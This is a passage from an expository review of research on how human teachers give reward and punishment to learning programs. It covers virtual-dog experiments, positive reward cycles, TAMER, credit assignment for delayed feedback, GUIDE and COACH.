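Teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards that these learners exploited. Rewards for the three correct steps before the house fell by about 0.01 to 0.03 a day, on a scale from −1 to 1, and fell no faster for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In experiment 3a, the planning programs, which were the best at exploiting rewards, received slightly more reward than the Q-learners.

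That comparison covers only rewards for correct steps. A teacher can also break a loop by punishing backward steps more heavily. Some teachers may have tried this, but the learners' failure to finish the task shows that any extra punishment was usually too small.

### Could the teachers have meant incentives after all?

A teacher who thinks of the dog as short-sighted would give the same feedback as one who is sending messages. If the dog cares only about the next treat, rewarding each correct step works as an incentive, and with a discount factor of 0 the two learners behave alike. In the preference questions, most participants thought that a dog would accept two scoldings in exchange for four praises, so they did not think it cared only about immediate reward. But a person can believe that a dog would like that mix of feedback without expecting it to plan a six-step detour to get it. The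 experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people teach as if the learner plans far ahead to collect rewards, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they use rewards as short-term incentives.

People may also intend to use incentives but design them badly. Ho and colleagues note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. In the live studies, teachers could see that the dog kept walking back and forth, but the cause was not obvious. They could easily have mistaken the dog for a slow learner, and the natural response to a slow learner is to keep rewarding the right steps. Removing the random steps in experiment 3b should have made the cause easier to spot, yet teachers still struggled.

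An experiment could separate intention from skill by telling some teachers that the dog simply collects treats and showing them the loop before they start. If they then reward the dog only when it arrives, the original failures came from a wrong belief about the learner. If they understand the problem and still reward every correct step, they must be using reward for something else. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the right context can prompt people to use reward as an incentive.

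Another possible explanation is that people teach in stages. A teacher might first reward any step on the path to show the dog where it may walk, and plan to teach the direction later. The early rewards would then create loops that the teacher meant to remove. When a scripted dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, rewards for the early steps shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that people are slow to withdraw them. In the live studies, though, the reward-maximising learners never mastered the task, so their teachers may have thought it was too soon for the next stage.

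Teachers could also assume that a dog has motives of its own. The formal models leave these out, but a real dog gets tired. If effort subtracted 0.12 from the dog's reward at every step in the worked example, looping forever would be worth about 0.3 and entering 0.88, even with a discount factor of 0.99. A teacher used to animals that don't pace for hours might never think to guard against a loop.

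The incentive and message hypotheses also overlap. If treats and shocks were arbitrary signals, a teacher could just as well use a shock to mean "correct", but Ho and colleagues consider that unlikely. A treat probably works as a message partly because it is pleasant, so in many settings people may use it as both an incentive and a message.

### How people take rewards and punishments from others

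Feedback works as a message only if the person who receives it takes it as one. *Punishment* examines this in four experiments. People expected a punishment that communicated disapproval but cost the offender nothing to be as effective as one that imposed a cost, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected learning to depend on how easily the offender could tell what the punisher meant. Most of these results concern what people expect to work, not whether costless punishment changes behaviour as much as a fine does.

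Ho and colleagues review other research in which learners' response to feedback depended on what they thought the teacher knew. When learners believed the teacher did not know their ability, they took praise well and criticism badly. When they believed the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed. Praise for an easy task from someone who knows your ability presumably suggests low expectations. The simple action-signalling model can't explain this reversal, because it relates feedback only to whether the action was correct. The learner would also need a model of what the teacher believes.

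Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that learners have good reason to treat social feedback as information. In one of their examples, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, which Allen doesn't much like at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he now finds it satisfying. A learner that only maximised praise would stop once the praise ended. The example is hypothetical, and a reward-maximising learner could also keep up an old habit for some time before unlearning it. But the example does explain why a learner would benefit from treating praise as information, since it can retain the lesson after the teacher is gone.

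In brain imaging studies, praise and approving faces activate some of the same areas as food or money. Ho and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that praise works as an incentive, because it concerns how the brain represents a reward once it has one. A person could first work out what a teacher meant by a smile and then represent the conclusion in the same areas that respond to money.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's verdict

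TAMER, the program behind the Tetris experiments, takes the action it predicts the teacher will rate highest and does not add up human reward. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* gives its full name as Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

TAMER assumes that the teacher rates actions consistently, according to a function H(s, a) that gives a rating for action a in state s. The program builds an estimate of this function, Ĥ. Each time the teacher responds, the program takes a numerical description of the state and action and adjusts Ĥ so that its prediction for them moves closer to the response. This turns the problem into supervised learning (predicting labels from examples), for which many more tools exist.

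Knox and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, a person who judges a move has already considered where it will lead. In Tetris, a teacher who punishes a badly placed piece is thinking of the lines it will block later. A human rating is therefore closer to an estimate of the action's long-run value than to the single-step reward that a Q-learner expects, and a program that added up future ratings would count the same consequences repeatedly. Second, people need only a moment to judge a move and send a rating, so the program can attribute each rating to recent behaviour.

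The design also reduces the need for random exploration. If the program keeps choosing a bad action, the teacher can punish the program until the action's predicted rating drops below that of an alternative.

Neither TAMER nor the action-signalling learner adds up future feedback, and both go into the house in the worked example, but they use the strength of a response differently. Suppose the dog on the bottom left tile gets a treat the one time it goes up, and praise each of the three times it goes right. TAMER's predictions settle at 1 for going up and 0.5 for going right, so it goes up. The action-signalling learner combines the evidence from all four responses. The three praises favour right by odds of about 20 to 1, while the treat favours up by about 7 to 1, so it goes right. Which choice is better depends on whether this teacher uses a treat to mean "better than praise" or simply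 "correct".

### How far ahead should a learner look?

TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested whether this is the right choice for human reward. They noticed that nearly all designers of earlier systems had used low discount factors for human reward, between 0.7 and 0.9, without remarking on it. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its program took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

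Knox and Stone suspected that the positivity bias caused this pattern. If people give mostly positive feedback, almost any loop of behavior will earn net positive reward, and a far-sighted learner will avoid the goal because reaching it ends the reward. They called this the positive circuits problem.

Knox and Stone's first test reused feedback from an earlier study, in which 19 people had used TAMER to teach a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could get over one of them. They had a reinforcement-learning program maximise each of the 19 resulting models of human reward over 4,000 attempts, with 15 different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. With 0.99, 18 of them led to the same result. The program often did well at first and then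 got worse as it learned more about where the reward was. For every model, it collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1, where it always failed, than at 0.

But these people had taught a short-sighted learner, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. In a second test, 42 people taught a live program to find its way through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route takes 19 steps. The researchers randomly assigned each person a program with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The program could recalculate the value of the whole maze between steps, so slow learning alone did not explain its failures. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The success rate at 0 differed significantly from the rates at 1 (p = 0.0006) and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not clearly from the rate at 0.7. Each group had only seven to ten people.

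Of the 42 teachers, 35 created at least one positive reward cycle, including everyone who gave more reward than punishment and half of those who gave more punishment. A teacher who gives more punishment than reward overall can therefore still create such a cycle by over-rewarding one part of the maze.

This experiment also complicates the finding that teachers do not adapt. The higher the discount factor, the more punishment teachers gave relative to reward. One teacher, whose program had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. Knox and Stone think people changed their feedback in response to the learner. But a teacher who had not changed strategy would also punish more if the learner behaved worse, so the correlation does not prove adaptation. Still, it shows why counting only the rewards for correct steps, as in the virtual-dog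 studies, could miss a change.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone found a way to make a far-sighted learner work. They left the maze unchanged for the teacher but changed the task for the program, so that reaching the goal returned the program to the start, where it could earn more reward, instead of ending the episode.

The same change would also get the dog into the house in the worked example. Suppose each of the three path steps before the house earns 0.5, and the dog returns to the start after entering. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the whole course is worth about 63 to a dog beside the house, compared with 12.3 for stepping back and forth, so the dog goes in.

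In this version, which had 107 teachers after exclusions, success no longer depended on the discount factor when it was below 1. Programs with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but the differences were not significant. Knox and Stone describe this as the first case of a program learning successfully from human reward while giving substantial weight to the future.

The far-sighted programs had also learned more than a single route to the goal. Knox and Stone took the programs that had learned to reach the goal and started them from each of ten squares off the best path. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When the usual route was then blocked, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 programs at 0.9 and none of those with lower discount factors. A program like TAMER copies the teacher's judgements of individual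 steps, so it has little guidance when those steps are no longer possible. The comparison is imperfect because programs with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the maze during training.

Designing a learner around the way people naturally give feedback therefore has a drawback. A learner that treats each response as a judgment of a single action avoids the loops, but it may not learn what the teacher was trying to achieve. A far-sighted learner can learn the goal itself, provided that it treats the task as endless and can recalculate the value of every position.

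The second condition is hard to meet outside a small maze. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with a program that mostly updated the values of positions near its current one, as learners in large environments usually have to. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, and the continuing version of the task no longer had a clear advantage over the original. The researchers think positive feedback raised the value of positions the program had already visited, while distant positions kept their starting value of zero, so the program stayed where people had already praised it.

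## When does the reward come, and which action does it refer to?

To use a reward as either an incentive or a message, a learner must be able to identify which action the reward is for. In the virtual-dog experiments, the action was clear because the dog took one step and then waited for a response. But a learner that acts several times a second will have taken more actions before the teacher can press a key. Credit assignment is the problem of matching feedback to the right action.

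Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people teach TAMER two tasks that run at different speeds. In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece a second, and the teacher could respond to each placement while the program worked on the next. The program therefore gave all the credit to the previous placement. In Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car between two hills, the program chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate actions one by one. Knox and Stone concluded that teachers can rate each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several a second. They did not look for the speed in between at which teachers can no longer keep up. A designer can slow down a simulation, though that may change the task, but can't do the same for a real helicopter in flight.

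Suppose a learner that acts every quarter of a second takes a wrong turn, then corrects it with its next two actions. The teacher's punishment for the wrong turn arrives after the correction. If the learner attributes the punishment to its latest action, it learns not to correct its mistakes. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback can hurt existing learning algorithms more than it helps them if they treat the feedback as immediate.

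### Where the figure of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds comes from

Researchers often put the teacher's delay at between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. MacGlashan and colleagues use this range and cite Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*. The reaction-time data behind TAMER's model of delay come from a different kind of task. Knox and Stone based their assumption that no teacher responds in under 0.2 seconds on a 1984 study in which Hockley timed people as they decided whether an item belonged to a small set that they could see or had memorised. The plot that Knox and Stone reproduce shows one participant's times for correct "no" answers, on an axis that runs to 1.6 seconds.

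The lower limit is fairly safe because someone who presses a key less than 0.2 seconds after an action has probably anticipated it. The upper limit has much weaker support. Knox and Stone used 0.6 seconds in Mountain Car, not 0.8, and gave no reason for the choice. Also, participants in a search task can find a definite answer at a glance, whereas a teacher has to decide whether a movement was good, which may depend on what happens next.

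Hockley's own results suggest that one range of delays won't fit every task. People took longer to respond as the number of items grew. In visual search, all the answers came later, including the fastest. In memory search, the fastest answers stayed about the same and the slow ones became slower. Teaching could easily involve both, since the teacher has to find what matters on the screen and remember what the learner was supposed to do with it. A learner can allow for the first kind of slowing by assuming a longer delay, but the second requires a distribution with a longer tail.

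### Dividing the credit

TAMER treats the delay as uncertain. The designer chooses a probability distribution over delays, and each recent action gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. If f is the density of the distribution, an action that began b seconds ago and ended a seconds ago receives

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

which is the area under f between a and b. The shares add up to 1.

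For example, a learner might start a new action every 0.25 seconds and receive a reward at 1.00 second. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, the reward refers to something that happened between 0.20 and 0.80 seconds, a stretch of 0.6 seconds. The first action (0 to 0.25) and the fourth (0.75 to 1.00) each overlap this stretch by 0.05 seconds, so each gets 0.05/0.6, or about 8%, of the credit. The second and third actions lie entirely inside it, so each gets 0.25/0.6, or about 42%.

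A single reward therefore doesn't show whether the second or the third action was the good one. Further rewards resolve the ambiguity if the surrounding actions vary. But if the learner brakes before every good turn, its predicted ratings for braking and turning will both rise.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* distinguishes two ways that programs use these shares. In the first, the program tries to predict the whole reward as a weighted average of the ratings it expects for the four actions. If those are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the weighted average is 0.83, so a reward of 1 produces an error of only 0.17 and a small correction, mostly to the two middle actions. In the second, the program splits a reward of 1 into separate ratings of 0.08, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.08 for the four actions, and adds any credit from later rewards. How good an action appears to be then partly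 depends on how often the teacher responds. If the teacher gives a reward of 1 after every action, each action's total is 1, but if the teacher presses only once for a good action, its total is at most 0.42.

According to the same survey, the best choice of distribution is unclear and largely unexplored, and researchers often settle for a uniform one. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car program used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A reward that came just as an action ended gave that action no credit and gave the three before it, counting back, 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. With 19 teachers, the program did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement-learning program for the first five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. Spreading credit over several actions evidently worked well enough for this task, but Knox and Stone compared no other delay distributions, so the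 result is little evidence for this one in particular.

*DQN-TAMER* models the delay in a teacher's feedback as a random number of steps, on the grounds that it changes with the teacher's concentration and the complexity of the situation. The algorithm still succeeded when the actual distribution of delays differed from the assumed one. This supports allowing for uncertainty about the delay, but it doesn't show how long real teachers take.

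### Shifts and traces

A simpler method is to apply each response to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. Real-time COACH, the program that MacGlashan and colleagues built for robots, makes a decision every 33 milliseconds and uses a shift of six steps, or 0.198 seconds. Used alone, this shift would credit the action the teacher had in mind only if the teacher reacted as fast as is plausible.

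The program therefore adds an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which older ones count for less. At every step it multiplies the record by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the action from six steps ago. When feedback arrives, the program changes its policy in proportion to the record. If λ is 0.95, an action from about 0.8 seconds ago has 40% of the weight of the newest one in the record.

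The table applies the three methods to the reward at 1.00 second. Here the shift is one step and λ is 0.5.

| Time of action (seconds) | Uniform delay, 0.2–0.8 s | Fixed shift | Fixed shift with trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–0.25 | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25–0.50 | 42% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.50–0.75 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75–1.00 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The trace weights add up to more than 100%, so a slower decay makes each response stronger as well as longer-lasting, unless the designer lowers the learning rate.

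If the teacher reacts early and means the fourth action, all three methods mostly credit the wrong action. They differ more when the teacher reacts late and means the first action, which gets a weight of 25% with the trace, 8% with the uniform distribution and 0% with the shift alone. If the delay puts that action entirely outside the 0.8-second limit, the uniform distribution also gives it no weight, but the trace still gives it a little.

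When the teacher is pleased with a long stretch of actions, the trace works best because it reaches furthest back, although it leaves out the fourth action, which came after the point the shift goes back to. The uniform distribution credits all four actions, though very unequally, and gives no credit to earlier ones. With a fixed shift alone, the teacher has to keep pressing to reward each action in turn. The drawback of a trace is that if the learner takes a wrong turn and then recovers well, praise for the recovery also strengthens the wrong turn. Real-time COACH deals with this by keeping several traces that decay at different rates and letting the teacher choose among them, either directly or through the choice of feedback value. The teacher knows which actions the feedback is for, but has to make this extra choice while the robot is moving.

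### Feedback on the next action

All three methods apply feedback only to past actions, so if the teacher sends a warning about the next action, the learner treats it as punishment for the previous one. Thomaz and colleagues found in Sophie's Kitchen that feedback about the next action is common enough to matter.

The error is sometimes harmless, because the steps just before a mistake often lead to it. It does more damage when the learner has been doing well. For example, a robot dog might walk correctly along a path and then turn its head towards the garden. If the teacher punishes the turn at once, a program with a backward-looking delay distribution lowers its ratings for walking along the path.

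Knox, Breazeal and Stone address this problem with a version of TAMER that accepts feedback on intended as well as past actions. They point out in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, a short report to a human–robot interaction conference in March 2012, that people can foresee the delayed outcome of a behaviour and respond immediately.

The worked example can illustrate the idea, although the researchers did not use these numbers. Suppose half of a teacher's messages concern the next action. The learner could then give 50% of the credit to the action it is about to take and divide the rest among the four past actions as before, giving them 4%, 21%, 21% and 4%. The learner has already selected its next action, so a punishment lowers that action's predicted rating before the learner takes it. If the rating falls below that of an alternative, the learner can switch and avoid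 the mistake. The 50% is arbitrary, and a designer would need to know how often teachers give warnings. If the figure were too high, the learner would apply praise for a finished action to the one it was planning.

The teacher also has to be able to see what the learner intends to do. A wheeled robot gives some sign of this when it turns towards a doorway, but a cartoon dog that jumps from tile to tile gives none. A pause before each action would allow time for a warning but would make the lesson slower.

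*Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* argues that punishment concerns both the last action and the next one. If so, it may be harder than praise to assign to the right actions. Knox and Stone had assumed that each signal refers to a single action. They expected this to be wrong at times but thought it would do little harm, because their method spreads credit over recent events. Spreading credit can account for a signal about two neighbouring past actions, but not one that is partly about a future action, because the method gives future actions no credit.

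### Fifty teachers and one delay

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) write in *GUIDE* that most earlier experiments with real-time feedback had fewer than ten teachers, often including the designers. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. In the GUIDE system, the teacher rates the learner continuously by moving the mouse over a scale, without clicking, so the learner receives a value at every step. The participants taught the learner three video games: Bowling, a search for treasure in a partly hidden maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the learner chases another player.

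Zhang and colleagues argue that continuous rating makes it reasonable to assume a constant delay. They shifted all ratings back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the two maze games, because these values worked best in preliminary trials on themselves. Both values are outside the usual range, and assumed delays vary widely between systems.

| System | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
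| TAMER | Mountain Car | 0.2 to 0.6 s, uniform |
| Real-time COACH | Physical robot | 0.198 s, plus a trace |
| Deep TAMER, in the GUIDE study | Bowling | 0.2 to 4 s, uniform |
| Deep TAMER, in the GUIDE study | Maze games | 0.2 to 1 s, uniform |
| GUIDE | Bowling | 2 s, fixed |
| GUIDE | Maze games | 1 s, fixed |

These values could all be right for their own tasks. In Bowling, the teacher probably waits to see where the ball goes, so the delay includes the time the result takes to appear, which can't be found from studies of reaction times. Moving a mouse to a chosen point also takes longer than pressing a key. A very wide window makes an exact figure unnecessary, but it spreads the credit over more actions, so each gets less. With a range of 0.2 to 4 seconds, no action in the quarter-second example would get more than 7% of the credit.

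In the maze games, participants taught GUIDE for ten minutes while a second program learned to imitate their ratings. That program then provided the ratings for another ten minutes. GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 teachers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER, a form of TAMER that learns from images, by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

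GUIDE's results are good evidence that untrained people can help a learner in real time, but not that a fixed shift is better than a delay distribution. GUIDE also used continuous ratings instead of Deep TAMER's separate positive and negative signals, and it added the game's own reward to the teacher's. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two methods.

The game's reward may also explain why GUIDE avoided the loops that other far-sighted learners get stuck in. GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99 and adds up human feedback as ordinary reward, the combination that failed in Knox and Stone's maze. But its two maze games subtract 1 for every step, and the teacher's rating cannot exceed 1. Walking in circles therefore never brings a net gain, even with constant full approval, whereas reaching the target brings 10.

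Before the lessons, participants took six cognitive tests, including one in which they clicked as soon as the screen changed colour. Those who clicked faster tended to train better hide-and-seek players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick responses matched the right moments better, which is plausible because everyone had the same one-second shift. But people with fast reflexes may also follow a fast game more easily. With six tests and three games to compare, one such relationship could also turn up by chance.

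A more direct test could use the recordings to shift each teacher's ratings back in time by different amounts and find the shift at which they best match the learner's progress towards the treasure. If the best shift varied much between people, using the same one for all 50 teachers would be a poor choice. The test would also have to allow for ratings that last longer than the behaviour that prompted them, since a rating stays the same until the teacher moves the mouse.

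### From ratings to comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused these recordings to improve what the learner does after the teacher has left. GUIDE's imitation program was designed to predict each rating directly, whereas Ji and Chen converted the ratings into comparisons. They took ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and compared all 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counted as better, unless the two ratings differed by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counted as a tie.

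They then trained a reward model, a program that assigns a number r to each clip, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

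The learners continued without a teacher for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. The new method beat GUIDE in all three games when it used feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, but it scored slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt when it used feedback from all 50. A second version, which decided every comparison by a vote among reward models trained on each of the 50 people's feedback, did best overall. In both maze games, it beat a detailed reward rule that experts had written for the task.

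Ji and Chen restrict comparisons to five seconds because they think teachers' standards change over a session. As evidence, they show clips from different times that look almost identical but have very different ratings. Errors in timing would produce the same pattern. If a rating refers to an event shortly before or after the clip, two identical clips can have different ratings because different events surrounded them.

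Short windows would not correct that error. The data contain about two ratings a second, so if a teacher takes half a second longer than the assumed delay, every rating is matched to the clip after the correct one, and the comparisons are based on mismatched ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that a warm-up phase could be used to set the best window length for each person. The same few minutes could also be used to measure the delay. A scripted learner could make obvious mistakes at known moments, and the program could record how long the teacher's rating takes to fall.

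## Does feedback depend on how good the learner already is?

A teacher may expect more of a learner as it improves during a session. Feedback is policy-dependent if it varies with how well the learner was already behaving. For example, a parent may applaud a toddler for putting on one shoe, but not a ten-year-old. A program that treats each response as a fixed judgment of an action will misinterpret feedback from a teacher who is judging progress.

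### Cobot gets less feedback as it learns

An early sign of this came from Cobot, a program that Isbell and colleagues released into LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it either stayed silent or took one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, quoting the sports pages of the *Boston Globe* or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in. Users rewarded or punished Cobot with typed commands, and it counted a hug or a spank as weaker feedback.

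Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Cobot's average reward fell, whereas successful reinforcement learning usually raises it. The total amount of feedback, rewards and punishments combined, also fell.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by October. The other is that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish an occasional mistake. The evidence for the second explanation comes from two of the most active users. User M gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot learned to choose a roll call for this user 99% of the time. User S gave feedback 69 times, and Cobot learned to comment on the social scene 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen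 at random. Both users got more of what they had rewarded, and both gave less feedback over time.

These records show that feedback can decline while a learner improves, but not that the improvement causes the decline. Users, including User M, may have lost interest over the five months. There was no comparison Cobot that failed to learn, so nobody knows how fast feedback would have fallen anyway. Feedback also doesn't always decline. In Sophie's Kitchen, players' feedback per action increased over most of the session.

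MacGlashan and colleagues list Cobot, Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments, and the first virtual-dog studies as cases in which teachers gave less feedback over time. They concede that tired teachers would produce the same pattern.

### A dog that improves on schedule

In experiments 2a and 2b, Ho and colleagues used a scripted dog whose improvement was fixed in advance. Experiment 2a was the eight-day lesson that ended with two perfect days and a six-step loop. Two perfect days might have been too few for teachers to stop rewarding the dog, so experiment 2b used a longer schedule. The dog got every step wrong on the first two days, had an error rate of 55% on the third and 10% on the fourth, and then made no mistakes for seven days. It walked the loop on the twelfth day and returned to 55% errors on the thirteenth.

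The loop begins with three correct steps, so feedback on the day of the loop also shows how much teachers still rewarded a correct step at the end.

| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teachers in the analysis | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days in a row | 2 | 7 |
| Daily change in reward for a correct step | −0.034 | −0.047 |
| Reward for a correct step on the day of the loop | 0.65 | 0.43 |
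| Total reward for the loop | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of ability ratings with true ability | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Correlation of improvement ratings with true improvement | 0.44 | 0.49 |

These rewards are for correct steps before the last one into the house, on a scale from −1 to 1. After a week without a mistake, the dog still earned 0.43 for such a step, close to the 0.5 that represents praise. At the rate of decline in experiment 2b, teachers would have needed about nine more days to stop rewarding these steps. In an earlier report on experiment 2a, Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

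Neither experiment rules out fatigue as a cause of the decline in rewards, because the dog's skill rose as the session went on and no group trained a dog that stayed equally bad. In experiment 2b, the dog stopped improving after the fifth day and performed perfectly for a week, so a teacher who responded only to its skill had no reason to keep cutting rewards, but a tired teacher did. Ho and colleagues describe the decline as steady up to the twelfth day, which slightly favours fatigue. However, teachers might also keep cutting rewards because they need several perfect days to be sure that the dog has learned the task, or because they are deliberately weaning it off rewards.

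The dog's relapse on the thirteenth day could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Ho and colleagues' analysis of the rewards ends at the twelfth day. If teachers had gone back to larger rewards for correct steps after the relapse, fatigue could not have been the only explanation.

### Can teachers tell how good the learner is?

Teachers can adjust their feedback to the learner's skill only if they notice it. After each day, participants in both experiments rated the dog's ability and, from the second day, how much it had improved since the day before. Their ability ratings very closely followed the dog's true ability, measured as one minus its error rate.

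The correlations show that teachers could tell a hopeless dog from a competent one, but they are weak evidence that teachers noticed finer differences, because the dog changed so much. In experiment 2a, a teacher who rated the dog's ability as 0 on the first two days and 1 on the next five would reach a correlation of 0.94 over those seven days.

Improvement was harder to judge. A day lasted at most six steps, and a dog with a 10% error rate gets four steps in a row right about 66% of the time, so teachers would often be unable to see a fall in the error rate from 10% to zero. The size of the correlation also depends heavily on how it is calculated. For improvement in experiment 2a, the earlier report gives 0.85 and the 2019 paper gives 0.44. Their figures for ability are nearly the same. Ability matters more here, because a teacher who judges a step against the dog's usual behaviour has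 to know what that behaviour is, not how fast it is changing.

### The same step after a different past

MacGlashan and colleagues varied the learner's earlier behavior and kept the length of the lesson the same. Their virtual dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by an unnecessarily long route that began with a step to the left, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. Each participant saw two runs of one kind and then an "alright" run. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave to the first step of that final run, on a slider from −50 to 50.

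| The dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

All three groups had trained the dog for two runs, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference. Teachers whose dog had previously behaved badly gave significantly different feedback from each of the other groups (p < 0.01). Whether they rewarded the step on average is less certain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 for their test statistic. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

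Neither the published paper nor the preprint by MacGlashan and colleagues gives the number of participants, but the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 25 people in each group. Some of the effect may also come from telling participants at the start how good their dog was.

The two negative results are odd if teachers simply compare a step with what the dog did before, because the dog that had been good was getting worse and should have received the harshest feedback. Instead, the mean was lowest for the dog that had not changed, although the difference between these two groups was not significant. Teachers of the unchanged dog had already seen the same detour twice. If they had punished it both times, they may have punished it more harshly the third time because the dog seemed to be ignoring them. They would still be responding to the dog's past, but to its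 failure to learn rather than its level of skill.

### The advantage function

As a model of policy-dependent feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. For a learner with policy π, the advantage of action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onwards, which equals the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one in that state. The advantage is therefore how much more or less reward the learner can expect from taking action a than from its usual behaviour in that state.

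Suppose a learner can choose between three actions with values of 2, 5 and 8, and its behavior everywhere else stays the same. If it always takes the worst action, V is 2, so the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. If it always takes the best action, V is 8, so the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3.

| What the learner usually does | V | Feedback on worst action | Feedback on middle action | Feedback on best action |
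|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the worst | 2 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Worst and middle equally often | 3.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Always the middle | 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Middle and best equally often | 6.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Always the best | 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

This feedback matches three strategies that animal trainers learn from behaviour analysis, the applied study of conditioning. Trainers reduce their rewards for a good action as the animal adopts it, just as feedback on the best action falls from +6 to 0. They give stronger feedback for larger improvements. They also reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better, as with the middle action.

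In a policy-independent model, the feedback for an action does not change as the learner improves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, gives TAMER as an example. In TAMER's model of feedback, the middle action gets the same rating throughout training.

The advantage function also explains why average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's progress. The advantages of a learner's actions average to zero under any fixed policy, good or bad. A learner that takes the worst and middle actions equally often gets −1.5 half the time and +1.5 the other half, and one that always takes the best action gets 0 every time. If users gave this kind of feedback, Cobot would have received less and less of it as it settled on what they liked.

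But the model only partly fits the dog experiments. It predicts no feedback for a dog whose behavior doesn't change, yet the dog that was "alright" throughout got −18.3. It also predicts no reward when a perfect dog takes a correct step, yet Ho and colleagues' dog still earned 0.43 after seven perfect days. Both results would make sense if people judge a step against a fixed standard as well as against the dog's usual behavior. They would then give some praise for a correct step even if the dog always takes it, and some blame for a detour even if the dog has never done better.

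Rewards in experiment 2a rose by about 0.06 with each step closer to the house, which is another small sign of a fixed standard. When the reward comes at the end, the value of a correct step also rises closer to the house, whereas its advantage for a perfect dog is zero everywhere. The rise in rewards was smaller in experiment 2b and not statistically significant.

### From the advantage function to COACH

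MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this model and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an actor-critic program, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, a correct critic's estimate equals the advantage. If a teacher's feedback is also close to the advantage, the program can use that feedback in place of the critic's estimate.

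After feedback f on action a in state s, COACH changes its policy by

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

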